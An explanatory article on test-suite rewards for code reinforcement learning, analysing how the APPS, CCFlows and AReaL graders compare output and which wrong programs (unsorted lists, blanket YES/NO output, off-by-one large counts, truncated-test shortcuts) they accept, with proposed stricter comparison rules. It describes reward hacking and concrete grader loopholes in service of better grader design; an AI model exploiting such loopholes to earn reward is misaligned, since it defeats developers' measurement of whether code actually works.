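# Running test suites as a reward for code reinforcement learning: pass-all rewards, output comparison and the wrong programs that score

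## How running tests becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, a procedure gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, scoring is usually the hard part, since no quick procedure can tell a good essay from a bad one. Programs are easier to score because a computer can run them and check their output. Programming contests have long done this. A server runs each submitted program on hidden inputs and accepts it only if every output is right. Developers of language models adopted this procedure and used its result as a reward.

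A *test case* is one input with its expected result, and a problem's *test suite* is its set of test cases. The *grader* is the software that runs a candidate program on the test suite, compares the results with the expected ones and returns a verdict.

### From problem statement to verdict

Consider a beginner's exercise: read a count n, then n integers between −1,000 and 1,000, and print the largest. Its test suite might hold three cases (a slash marks a line break):

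| Input | Expected output |
|---|---|
| 3 / 4 9 2 | 9 |
| 1 / 7 | 7 |
| 4 / 5 5 1 0 | 5 |

In this form the exercise is a *stdin/stdout task*: the program reads text from its standard input and prints its answer as text. The same exercise can also come as a *call-based task*, in which the candidate writes a function and the grader calls it and inspects the returned value:

```python
# the candidate's code
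def largest(nums):
    return max(nums)

# one of the grader's tests
assert largest([4, 9, 2]) == 9
```

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced APPS, a collection of 10,000 problems from coding websites that includes both formats. Both are still in use. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents an open training recipe from Amazon whose coding stage has 29,405 problems, 53% call-based and the rest stdin/stdout.

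In Chang and colleagues' recipe, the model receives the problem statement and an instruction to put its Python code in a fenced block, between two lines of three backticks. Generation involves chance, so repeated runs on the same problem yield different programs, and they sample 64 of them. The grader extracts the last fenced Python block from each response and ignores the rest, including any earlier draft. Their model already followed the format in 98 to 100% of responses when this stage began, so they saw no need to penalise bad formatting. Other set-ups reward correct formatting. The example in Swift's *Code Training with GRPO*, a guide to a training framework, gives it a tenth of the weight of correct code.

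Next the grader has to run a program that nobody has read and that may delete files or never stop. It does this in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the machine. The sandbox in the *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) isolates programs from files and the network, supports 36 programming languages, and handles more than 1,000 executions at once. The grader also limits time and memory, so programs that never finish are stopped. Contest problems have their own limits; one in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) allows 2 seconds and 256 MB. A training grader can allow much more time. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), the limit is three times the running time of a known correct solution, but at least 10 seconds and at most 30. If the known solution takes 0.1 seconds, a program can be up to 100 times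 slower and still finish within the limit.

For each test, the grader then compares the program's output with the expected result. The outputs are values in call-based tasks and text in stdin/stdout tasks, where somebody has to decide how much a stray space or a rounded decimal should matter. A crash or an overrun counts as a failed test. Chang and colleagues run at most 50 tests per problem and choose them by a fixed pseudo-random rule, so that every program for a given problem is run on the same tests and none scores higher because its tests happened to be easier.

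### The pass-all reward

The grader now has a list of passed and failed tests, and training needs a single number. The usual choice is the *pass-all reward*: 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Write the test suite as m pairs of an input I and an expected output O, and write Exec(C, I) for what program C outputs on input I. The formula, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give it in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, is then

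$$R(C) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Exec}(C, I_j) = O_j \text{ for every } j = 1, \dots, m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Under a pass-all reward, a program that fails one of fifty tests scores 0, the same as a program that doesn't start. Some developers give partial credit instead, but *RefineRL* (2026) describes pass-or-fail as "the standard sparse reward commonly used in code RL". "Sparse" means that most attempts at hard problems earn nothing.

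Xu and colleagues state the formula for an "assumed ideal test suite". *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) specifies that such a suite must be complete and have trustworthy expected outputs. The same formula is used with real suites, which don't meet these requirements.

### From reward to model update

A reward of 1 is not very informative on its own. On an easy problem every program earns it; on a hard one it marks a rare success that training should reinforce. *Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, deals with this by comparing each program only with other programs for the same problem. It samples a group of G programs, collects their rewards r₁ to r_G, and gives each program an *advantage*:

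$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A program's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The training software raises the probability of a response with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of one with a negative advantage. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the update.

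Suppose the model writes eight programs and two pass. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, up to rounding. Every token (word or word fragment) in a response receives the same advantage, in the reasoning as well as the code, because the test result doesn't show which line made the program pass.

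With other numbers of passes, a group of eight gives:

| Programs that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

In the first and last rows, where all eight programs fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model does not change. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove a more general result in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With rewards of 0 and 1, the update from one problem is a direction, pointing from the failed responses towards the successful ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a given direction, the update is therefore strongest when half the responses pass and zero when they all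 pass or all fail.

Unanimous groups are common. If each program passes with probability p, a group of G is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, that probability is under 1% if the model solves the problem half the time, but 66% if it solves the problem 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal. Larger groups are unanimous less often. With the 64 samples that Chang and colleagues draw, the 66% falls to about 4%.

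Developers also filter the problems and answers used in training. *DAPO* (2025) discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. Chang and colleagues train with a close relative of GRPO, in which uniform groups also provide no learning signal, but they filter problems before training starts. They drop problems that their model solves in all four attempts and keep those it fails every time, since later attempts may succeed. To guard against impossible problems and broken tests, they also require at least one sampled solution from a separate, stronger model to pass.

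Their coding stage raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt on LiveCodeBench v6, a benchmark of contest problems, from 68.6% to 75.9%. The share solved at least once in eight attempts rose much less, from 85.1% to 87.4%. This is roughly what one would expect, because training on groups of attempts where some pass and some fail mostly makes the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

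### How the method became standard

Earlier work had trained program-writing models on execution results, but only for small special-purpose languages. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did it for Python with a pretrained language model. Its reward had four levels: −1.0 for a program that does not compile, −0.6 for one that crashes, −0.3 for one that fails any test and +1.0 for one that passes them all. CodeRL scored each program relative to the one the model writes when it always picks the most likely next token, an early counterpart of GRPO's group average. A second network estimated which parts of a program mattered. The system solved 2.69% of APPS problems at the first attempt, a record at the time. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) let a model try up to three times, with failures on a public set of tests returned to it as feedback. The final reward was +1 for passing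 all tests, including a private set, and −1 otherwise. The private tests were kept apart partly because a model that sees expected outputs in its feedback can copy them into its next answer. RLEF training raised the solve rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from 27.5% to 40.1% on the test problems of CodeContests, a dataset of programming contest problems.

The Chinese company DeepSeek brought the reward into the training of general-purpose models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) mentions test-case feedback on problems from the practice site LeetCode, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reinforcement learning at scale with GRPO, using 16 samples per question, on 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug-fixing tasks. Tests were already a bottleneck because the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder do not publish their original tests, so DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate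 inputs. It used known correct submissions to discard invalid tests, then kept the tests that exposed known wrong submissions. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) opens by calling reinforcement learning for code correctness "now established" and moves on to rewarding speed, which is harder. In the Amazon recipe, reinforcement learning for code correctness is one of eight stages.

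This reward appealed to researchers partly because they believed it was hard to cheat. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* called rule-based checks "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". Chang and colleagues schedule their coding stage early because they consider its reward among the least vulnerable to *reward hacking*, or earning the reward without doing what it was designed to measure. The belief is plausible when the alternative is a neural network that scores answers, because persuasive prose has no effect on a comparison of outputs, but that comparison covers only the inputs in the test suite.

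### Why finitely many tests cannot establish correctness

Here is a program for the exercise above:

```python
n = int(input())
best = 0
for x in input().split():
    if int(x) > best:
        best = int(x)
print(best)
```

The program prints 9, 7 and 5 on the three tests and earns a reward of 1, but it is wrong. The variable `best` starts at 0, so on the input 2 / −3 −8 the program prints 0, which is not one of the numbers. Exposing the mistake requires a test with only negative numbers, so twenty more tests with positive numbers would not help.

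No finite list of tests removes the difficulty completely. If n can go up to 100, the exercise has about 10³³⁰ possible inputs, and the test suite checks only three of them. Any program that gives the expected outputs for those three gets full reward, including one that recognises the inputs and prints stored answers, which is called *hard-coding*. If the expected output and the comparison are sound, a failed test proves that the program is wrong, but a pass shows only that the program agrees with the suite. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) shows how small the bug can be, with two Fibonacci programs that differ in one token. One checks for n = 0 and the other for n < 0, and both earn full reward on the same tests.

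A separate weakness is that a program can pass by guessing, but more tests make this less likely. A program that answers YES or NO at random has a one in four chance of passing two tests, and about a one in a million chance of passing twenty.

### The errors a grader can make

Each verdict can be right or wrong in two ways:

| | Grader accepts (reward 1) | Grader rejects (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
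| **Correct program** | true positive | false negative |
| **Wrong program** | false positive | true negative |

The program that starts from 0 is a *false positive*, a wrong program that the grader accepts. Graders can also produce *false negatives* by rejecting correct programs. The sample record in Swift's guide shows how this can happen. The task is to reverse as few binary words as possible so that all the words can form a chain, with each word starting with the last digit of the previous one. For the words 0001, 1000, 0011 and 0111, the stored answer is to reverse the third. Reversing the fourth also works, and the problem statement allows any valid answer, but a grader that requires the stored text would give a program with that answer a reward of 0.

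*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* adds the *slow positive*, a program that gives right answers but is too slow for the problem's limits, and passes only because the tests are too small. For example, a program that finds the largest number by comparing every number with every other finishes instantly on four numbers but takes far too long on a million.

Two rates summarise a grader. The *true positive rate* is the share of correct programs that it accepts, and the *true negative rate* is the share of wrong programs that it rejects. A high true negative rate sounds like protection against false rewards, but much depends on how many of the programs are wrong to begin with. Hendrycks and colleagues supply a good example. Their test set had 890 problems with only two test cases each. An early language model, GPT-Neo, passed 12 of them, and when the researchers read those 12 programs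 they found that 8 were wrong. They put the false positive rate at 8 out of 886 wrong programs, under 1%, which makes the true negative rate about 99%. Yet two thirds of the accepted programs were wrong. (The AlphaCode paper uses "false positive rate" for this second ratio, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.)

For training, the second ratio matters more, because only accepted programs earn the reward. Nearly everything GPT-Neo wrote was wrong, so accepting just 1% of its wrong programs was enough to outnumber its few correct ones. The same applies to a much stronger model on problems it almost never solves. On those problems, a group of eight programs is also likely to contain a single accepted one, which gets an advantage of +2.65 whether or not it is correct.

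## The APPS grader: how output is compared, and which wrong output it accepts

APPS comes with its own grader, a Python file called `testing_util.py`, which Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 to measure how well language models program. Other developers have since copied it, in at least one case into a system that trains models. For stdin/stdout tasks, the grader makes up to five different comparisons between the printed and the expected output, and a program passes the test if any one succeeds. Each comparison accepts some correct programs that a plain text comparison would reject, but together they also accept clearly wrong output, such as an unsorted list in a sorting task.

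### Running the program

The grader treats a task as call-based if the test suite contains a function name, and as a stdin/stdout task otherwise. For a stdin/stdout task, it wraps the candidate program in a function, adds some common imports, replaces standard input with the test's input, and collects the printed output as a list of lines. Each test has a 4-second time limit.

The program runs in the same Python process as the grader's comparison code. Before running it, the grader disables many functions that could do damage, such as those that delete files or kill processes. The code includes a warning that this "is NOT a security sandbox".

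Running programs this way makes the grader reject some correct ones before it compares any output. Many Python programmers put their main code under the line `if __name__ == "__main__":`, so that it runs only when the file is run as a script. The grader loads the file as a module, so the condition is false, the program prints nothing, and it fails. Programs that read input through `sys.stdin.buffer`, a common trick for speed, crash because the grader's substitute for standard input has no `buffer` attribute. Programs that finish by calling `exit()` also crash because it is one of the functions the grader disables, although `sys.exit()` works.

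For each test, the grader records `True` for a pass, `False` for wrong output, or −1 for a crash or a timeout. Code that doesn't load gets a single −2. Python treats every number except zero as true, so `all([-2])` is true, and a trainer who used `all` to compute a pass-all reward would give full reward to a program with a syntax error. The APPS evaluation script makes the same mistake, though harmlessly. It is supposed to print a message when a program doesn't pass every test, but it prints nothing for a program that crashed on every test.

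### The five comparisons

Below, an *item* is a piece of text between spaces, such as a number or a word.

| Check | What has to agree | Correct output it rescues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trimmed text | The whole text, ignoring spaces at the ends of the output and of its lines | `1 2 3` with a stray space at the end |
| 2. Text without blank lines | The lines in order, ignoring blank ones | Answers with an empty line between them |
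| 3. Numbers | The number of lines, and the value on each line to within a tolerance | `0.33333333` for `0.3333333333` |
| 4. Sets | The set of items on each line, and the set of such lines | `6 3 2 1` for `1 2 3 6`, where the problem allows any order |
| 5. Rounded sets | The same sets, with every number rounded to three decimals | `0.50 0.25` for `0.5 0.25` |

The first check, *exact match*, tests whether the texts are equal after trimming. It is enough for most correct programs. For example, a loop that prints a space after each number leaves an extra space at the end of the line, which trimming removes. The second check deals with blank lines and also helps when the stray spaces are in the stored expected output.

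The third check applies only if every printed and expected line is a single number. It exists because programs can calculate the same decimal in different ways and print different numbers of digits.

The fourth check turns each line into a set of items and the whole output into a set of those lines, so it ignores order and repetition both within a line and between lines. The code doesn't explain why, but it's probably because some contest problems accept answers in any order. The check also ignores irregular spacing, such as two spaces between numbers where the expected output has one.

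The fifth check rounds the numbers in those sets. A comment in the code explains that this is so "similar numbers are treated as identical". The check handles lines that the third check can't parse because they contain several decimals, such as a pair of coordinates. It works only if every item is a number. If the expected line is `Case 1: 0.5` and the program prints `Case 1: 0.50`, the word "Case" makes the conversion fail and the grader rejects a correct answer.

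An output needs to pass only one check, so the verdict depends on the loosest check that applies. For text, that is effectively check 4, which compares outputs as sets of lines and each line as a set of items, because almost any output that passes check 1 or 2 would also pass it. The grader applies this rule to every problem because it reads only inputs, expected outputs and perhaps a function name, none of which indicates whether the problem statement allows any order or any rounding. A sorting task therefore gets the same leniency as a task where order doesn't matter.

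### Tolerance that grows with the answer

There are two common ways to say how close a number must be. An *absolute tolerance* is a fixed distance, such as 0.01. A *relative tolerance* is a fraction of the expected answer, such as one part in 100,000, so it is small for small answers and large for large ones. The third check calls `allclose`, a function in the numerical library numpy, which adds an absolute and a relative tolerance together. The grader leaves both at numpy's default values, so a number passes if

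$$|\text{output} - \text{expected}| \le 10^{-8} + 10^{-5} \cdot |\text{expected}|$$

For different expected answers, this allows the following errors:

| Expected answer | Largest error accepted (approximately) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000001 |
| 1 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10,000,000,000,000 |

This rule is reasonable for measured or calculated decimals, but the check applies it to integers too, and many programming problems ask for a count, which must be exact. If the expected answer is 100000 and the program prints 100001, the difference is 1 and the limit is 1.00000001, so the wrong count passes. The grader rejects an error of one when the expected answer is 99,999, because the limit is then just under 1, but accepts it from 100,000 upwards.

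Here is a program for a beginner's problem, printing the sum of the integers from 1 to n:

```python
n = int(input())
print(int(n * (n + 1) / 2))
```

The formula is right, but in Python a single slash produces a floating-point number, which holds only about 16 significant digits. This makes no difference for small n, but for n = 999,999,997 the program prints 499999997500000000 instead of 499999997500000003. A problem setter who includes a very large n is often trying to catch this mistake. Exact match would reject the answer, but the APPS grader accepts it because it allows an error of about 5 trillion for an expected value of that size.

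The tolerance is less of a problem when wrong answers are scattered over a wide range. Many contest problems ask for the remainder when a huge count is divided by 1,000,000,007, and a bug there usually produces a remainder unrelated to the right one. Even when the right answer is near the top of the range, where the tolerance is widest, a random answer has only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of falling within it. The tolerance mainly lets through small errors in large answers, such as an off-by-one, a lost digit, or a missing case that adds little to the total.

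Whether a wrong number passes also depends on the layout of the output. A program that prints `100001` instead of `100000` passes if the number is on its own line. But if the expected line is `100000 5`, a program that prints `100001 5` fails, because check 3 can't parse two numbers on one line and the sets in checks 4 and 5 differ.

### An unsorted list and a program that answers everything

Now take a sorting problem. The input is a count followed by a line of integers, and the program should print the integers in increasing order. For the list `3 1 2` the expected output is `1 2 3`. This program ignores the count and prints the list as it came:

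```python
input()
print(input())
```

The program prints `3 1 2`. Checks 1 and 2 fail because the text differs, and check 3 fails because the line is not a single number. Check 4 compares the numbers as sets, and the set of 3, 1 and 2 equals the set of 1, 2 and 3, so the program passes. Putting each integer on its own line would not prevent this, because the lines are also compared as a set.

Any problem whose answer is an ordering has the same weakness. Suppose the task is to print the order in which n numbered runners finish a race. The expected output always contains each number from 1 to n once, so the grader accepts a program that prints `1 2 3 ... n` without reading the race data. The grader also ignores repetition, so if the expected output is the sorted list `1 1 2`, it accepts `1 2` and `2 1 2 2`.

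Yes-or-no problems lead to a still simpler program. Contest inputs often bundle many separate questions into one test, with one line of output for each. For four questions the expected output might be YES, NO, NO, YES, on four lines. Consider this as the candidate:

```python
print("YES")
print("NO")
```

As a set of lines, the expected output has only two elements, YES and NO. The program printed both without reading any of the input, so it passes, and it would also pass if the test had four hundred questions.

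Extra questions make this program more likely to pass a test, although they make ordinary guessing less likely to succeed. The program passes whenever the correct answers include both YES and NO. If a test has ten questions and each answer is equally likely to be YES or NO, this happens with probability 1 − 2/2¹⁰, or 99.8%. The program passes a suite of ten such tests with a probability of 98%, whereas a program that guessed each answer would have to be right a hundred times in a row.

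### Rounding to three decimals

The fifth check is the loosest for small numbers. Suppose the expected answer is 0.0001 and the program prints 0.0004, which is four times too large. The third check rejects this output because the error is 0.0003 and the tolerance is about 0.00000001. The fifth check then rounds both numbers to three decimals, gets 0.000 for each, and accepts the output.

By the same rule, a program that prints `0` passes any test where the expected answer is a positive number below 0.0005. This matters for problems about rare events, where many correct answers are tiny probabilities. Because the grader compares the rounded numbers as sets, a single `0` can also match a whole line of them. If the expected line is `0.0001 0.0002 0.0003`, all three numbers round to zero and the set contains only one zero, so `0` passes.

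Rounding can also reject answers that a tolerance would accept. The numbers 0.1234999 and 0.1235001 differ by 0.0000002, but one rounds to 0.123 and the other to 0.124. If each number is alone on its line, the third check accepts the pair before rounding matters. If a second number shares the line, the third check doesn't apply, and the grader rejects an answer that is right to six decimals while accepting one that is wrong by a factor of four.

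### What a pass-all reward still catches

A pass-all reward stops many of the programs above, because a program wrongly accepted on one test earns nothing unless it also passes the rest. The program that prints YES and NO fails any test that has only one question or whose answers are all YES, because the expected set then has only one line. A program whose count is off by one fails any test with an answer below 100,000, and the program that always prints zero fails any test where the answer is a probability of one half. Most suites contain a few small tests like these, so a program that exploits the checks by accident will usually fail at least one test.

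No test can expose the sorting program, however, because the unsorted list and the sorted list always contain the same items. Tests can't expose the program with the floating-point sum either, because its answers are correct up to about 9,000,000,000,000,000 and beyond that its errors are far smaller than the tolerance. Developers usually respond to false positives by adding tests, but that wouldn't correct the reward for either program.

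A model can earn reward this way without knowing anything about the grader, by writing an ordinary buggy program such as a sort that leaves two elements in the wrong order. GRPO gives that program a large positive advantage if the rest of its group crashes. If the others sort correctly, all the rewards are equal, so training doesn't distinguish the broken program from the correct ones.

### Returned values

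The grader is much stricter with call-based tasks. It compares the returned value with the expected one using Python's `==`, without set comparison or numerical tolerance. A function that adds 0.1 and 0.2 returns 0.30000000000000004, so it fails a test that expects 0.3.

There is one odd exception. When the expected value is a list, the grader also accepts a return value equal to the list's first element. Some suites probably store each answer inside a one-element list, so that the answer 7 appears as `[7]`, and the exception unwraps it. But the grader doesn't check that the list has only one element. Suppose the task is to return the positions of two numbers that add up to a target, and the suite stores the answer directly as `[0, 1]`. A function consisting of `return 0` passes that test, along with every other test where the first position is 0. (Comparing with `==` has another weakness,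 since the candidate's code can return an object that redefines equality.)

### CCFlows: fixed tolerance and truncated tests

Other developers reworked the comparison in *CCFlows*, a code repository with a grader for Codeforces problems. According to its first line, the grader is "based heavily" on the APPS metric. It runs programs in much the same way, but it fixes one fault by setting `__name__` to `"__main__"`, so that programs with the usual main block run.

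The CCFlows grader drops the five checks. It converts both outputs to lower case, reduces every run of spaces and line breaks to one space, and splits each output into items. The two lists must have the same length, and their items must agree in order. This rejects the unsorted list and the program that prints YES and NO. Two items agree if their text is the same, if they are equal as integers, or if they differ as decimals by less than 0.01.

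That last condition is an absolute tolerance, and its faults are the opposite of a relative tolerance's. It is far too loose for small answers. If the expected answer is 0.0001, both 0.0004 and 0.009 pass. It can also be too strict for large decimals. If the expected answer is 31415926.54 and a program prints 31415926.5, the grader rejects the output because it is off by 0.04. That error is about one part in a billion, and APPS would have accepted the answer.

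The grader can also accept wrong integers. It first compares two items as integers, but if they differ, it then compares them as floating-point numbers. It still rejects 100001 when the expected answer is 100000, because they differ by 1. In the sum problem, however, converting the expected answer, 499999997500000003, to a floating-point number rounds it to 499999997500000000. The faulty program printed that value because of the same rounding, so the difference is zero and the grader accepts the wrong answer.

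Ignoring case suits Codeforces problems that accept both "yes" and "Yes". But in a problem about converting text to capitals, it lets a program pass by printing its input unchanged.

A stranger gap comes from the data. According to a comment in the code, the test cases scraped from the web may be incomplete. In such tests, the text breaks off with three dots. The grader has an option for using them anyway. When it is on, and a test's input or expected output ends in three dots, the grader does the following:

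1. If the input is truncated, it removes the last line of the input.
2. It runs the program and forgives two kinds of error, running out of input and failing to convert a value, since a shortened input could cause either in a correct program.
3. It removes the last line of what the program printed.
4. If nothing is left, the program passes. Otherwise the grader compares items only as far as the shorter of the two lists goes.

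A program passes such a test if it prints nothing, prints any single line, or immediately crashes with a conversion error. The option is off by default in the grader's outer function but on by default in the two inner functions, so developers who call either of those directly get it unless they turn it off.

An empty program would still fail the complete tests in the suite. The worrying case is a program that solves small inputs by a slow method and gives up on large ones:

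```python
n = int(input())
if n <= 1000:
    solve_slowly(n)
```

Tests are truncated because they are long, so the truncated ones tend to be the largest, which are there to catch slow programs. A slow program that tries to solve them would run out of time and fail. If it instead stops and prints nothing on large inputs, it passes the truncated tests and still solves the small ones correctly.

### LiveCodeBench, verl and AReaL

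In a comparison of benchmarks, *LiveCodeBench* (2025), the paper on the contest benchmark of that name, marks APPS as lacking robust evaluation by tests. LiveCodeBench's own suites include several large tests meant to stop slow solutions. These are useful for that purpose, but they don't make up for a loose output comparison, and the floating-point sum shows why.

Code from the LiveCodeBench grader also went into AReaL, an open system for reinforcement learning of language models. In inclusionAI's *Support functioncall for math and code verify*, a code change with a 2025 copyright line, a comment near the top of the grader gives LiveCodeBench as the source. The text of the APPS file is still recognisable in it. When a program exceeds the overall time limit, the APPS and AReaL graders both fill in 21 failed results. A comment in each, with the same misspelling "smaple", explains that 21 is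 the average number of tests per problem in the APPS test set.

This copy serves as a training reward. An example script in the same change trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a file of APPS problems, with eight programs in each group. inclusionAI's *AReaL* code applies the pass-all rule, giving a reward of 1 unless some result differs from `True`. The codes −1 and −2 differ from `True`, so a crash scores 0. But a problem with an empty list of tests has no failures, so every program that loads earns a reward of 1.

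The 2025 AReaL version has checks 1 and 2 unchanged, but checks 4 and 5 are commented out, so the unsorted list, the program that prints YES and NO, and 0.0004 for 0.0001 all fail. The change could have come from either project.

Check 3 now skips `allclose` if every line is an integer, so 100001 fails when the expected answer is 100000, and the floating-point sum fails too. This repair is incomplete because the grader tests for integers with Python's `isdigit`, which is true only for text made up entirely of digits. A minus sign is not a digit, so when the expected answer is −100000, the output −100001 goes to `allclose` and passes. A space after the number has the same effect because the grader hasn't trimmed the printed lines yet, so `100001` followed by a space passes for `100000`. The condition also covers the output as a whole, so if one line contains a decimal, the tolerance applies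 to every line.

Removing the two set checks also made the grader reject some correct output, because those checks had tolerated some differences in spacing and decimal formatting. The AReaL version rejects `0.50 0.25` when the expected output is `0.5 0.25`, and it rejects a line with two spaces between numbers where the expected output has one. It keeps the exception for returned lists, so `return 0` still passes when the expected value is `[0, 1]`. It does unwrap the `if __name__ == "__main__"` block at the end of a program, so the code inside runs.

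In a later AReaL change, inclusionAI's *Support behavior importance weight capping and update evaluation scripts*, the evaluation grader starts a separate process for each program, which writes its results to a file. If the file is missing, the program scores 0, so a program can't score by ending the process early.

The code-grading module in verl, another open training framework, is called `prime_code`. The name matches *PRIME* (2025), a method that rewards the intermediate steps of a model's work. The developers of PRIME announced on 12 March 2025 that it had become part of verl's main branch. Neither the name nor the date settles which comparisons the module makes, and a grader can change from one version to the next. A developer can find out in a few minutes by running programs that print known outputs. These eight separate the graders whose code is described above:

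| Expected | Printed | Correct? | APPS | AReaL (2025) | CCFlows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `1 2 3` | `3 1 2` | No | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| `YES / NO / NO` | `YES / NO` | No | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| `100000` | `100001` | No | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| `-100000` | `-100001` | No | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| `499999997500000003` | `499999997500000000` | No | accepts | rejects | accepts |
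| `0.0001` | `0.0004` | No | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| `ABC` | `abc` | No | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| `0.5 0.25` | `0.50 0.25` | Yes | accepts | rejects | accepts |

(A slash marks a line break. The sixth row assumes a problem that asks for more than three correct decimals, the first a problem where order matters, and the seventh one where capitals matter. The CCFlows column is for complete tests.)

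### Rules for comparing output

Most of these errors have one cause: the grader guesses what kind of answer the problem wants, and gives the program the benefit of every guess. The remedy is to store that information with the problem. A grader should compare integers exactly, as text or as whole numbers, and never convert them to floating point. It should keep the order of items and lines and require the right number of each. It should allow a numerical tolerance only if the problem statement gives one, and then use the stated value. A short function can do all of this:

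```python
def same(printed, expected, tol=None):
    got = [s.split() for s in printed.splitlines() if s.strip()]
    want = [s.split() for s in expected.splitlines() if s.strip()]
    if tol is None or [len(s) for s in got] != [len(s) for s in want]:
        return got == want
    return all(close(g, w, tol)
               for gs, ws in zip(got, want)
               for g, w in zip(gs, ws))

def close(g, w, tol):
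    if g == w:
        return True
    try:
        g, w = float(g), float(w)
    except ValueError:
        return False
    return abs(g - w) <= tol * max(1, abs(w))
```

The function ignores blank lines and extra spaces, which covers the legitimate purpose of checks 1 and 2 and part of check 4. Everything else must match exactly unless `tol` is set. If it is set, the two outputs must still have the same shape, but each number may be off by up to `tol`, or by `tol` times the expected value if that value is larger than 1, which is a common convention in contests. With `tol` set to 0.000001 for the two rows with decimals and left unset for the others, the function gives the right verdict on all eight rows.

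Some problems ask for both a count and an average, and a single tolerance would apply to the count as well. These problems need a separate setting for each part of the output. Strict comparison of form also rejects some correct programs. If the expected output is `2`, a program that prints `2.0` fails unless the problem has a tolerance. This does fairly little harm in training, because the problem statement normally specifies the format and the model can learn to follow it.

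A general text comparison cannot grade problems that accept answers in any order, or several different answers. Each of these problems needs a special judge, a program written for that problem to decide whether an output is valid. If a problem has no special judge, leaving it out of the training set is safer than loosening the comparison for all the others.

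## ScaleBox: grading problems that have more than one correct answer

Leaving out every problem that needs a special judge would remove about one problem in seven from a large public collection. This estimate comes from Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleBox*, which describes a system for running and grading programs during training. They had a language model, Qwen3-235B, read the statements of 34,757 Python problems from the PrimeIntellect dataset and decide whether exact match would be enough to grade each one. The model decided that exact match would not be enough for 14.57% of them, or about 5,060 problems. Of these, 78.26% allow several different outputs, and 21.74% require decimals to within some tolerance.

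The model's instructions listed typical signs that a problem has several valid answers, such as the phrase "print any of them". Zheng and colleagues don't report checking its labels by hand, so the percentages are a model's estimate. The share also depends on where the problems come from. The same team had another model classify a filtered set of 26,000 problems, and it picked out 2,800, or about 11%. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at about a quarter for the contest site Codeforces alone.

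### What the 59% rejection rate covers

Zheng and colleagues also found that exact match rejects 59.01% of correct solutions to problems that need a special judge. Their introduction limits the figure to those problems, but a later passage omits the limit and could be read to mean that exact match rejects most correct solutions in the whole collection. That can't be right unless exact match also fails on a huge number of problems with a single right answer. If every problem has the same number of correct solutions, the wrongly rejected ones make up about 8.6% of all correct solutions in the collection.

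These solutions come with the problems as references. A reference solution may pass exact match only because somebody ran it to produce the expected output. A model's program doesn't have that advantage, so exact match may well reject more than 59% of correct programs for these problems during training.

### Three files and an exit code

For each test, ScaleBox gives the special judge three files:

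| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `stdin.txt` | The test's input |
| `stdout.txt` | The reference output, which is the expected output in the test suite |
| `answer.txt` | The candidate program's output |

The judge exits with code 0 to accept the output and 1 to reject it. A Python program that crashes also exits with code 1, so a judge that crashes while parsing garbled output rejects it. Human problem setters use similar judges. piskoviste's *batch checker*, a documentation page for a contest tool, describes judges that take the same three files and return a score between 0 and 1.

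The icip-cas *ScaleBox* code repository includes a small example in which a program must read a number and print two numbers that add up to it. For the input 7, the reference output is `3 4` and the candidate program prints `6 1`. The judge adds 6 and 1, finds that the sum equals 7, and accepts the answer.

ScaleBox runs the judge only if the output fails exact match, because judges take extra computing time. The judge can therefore overturn only rejections. ScaleBox's exact match ignores differences in spacing and small numerical differences, so it can accept a slightly wrong number without the judge ever checking it.

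### Writing n as a sum of k integers

The paper illustrates special judges with the Codeforces problem *B. Same Parity Summands*. The program receives up to 1,000 pairs of numbers n and k. For each pair, it must find k positive integers, all even or all odd, that sum to n. If such integers exist, it prints YES and lists them on the next line. Otherwise it prints NO. If several sums work, it may print any of them.

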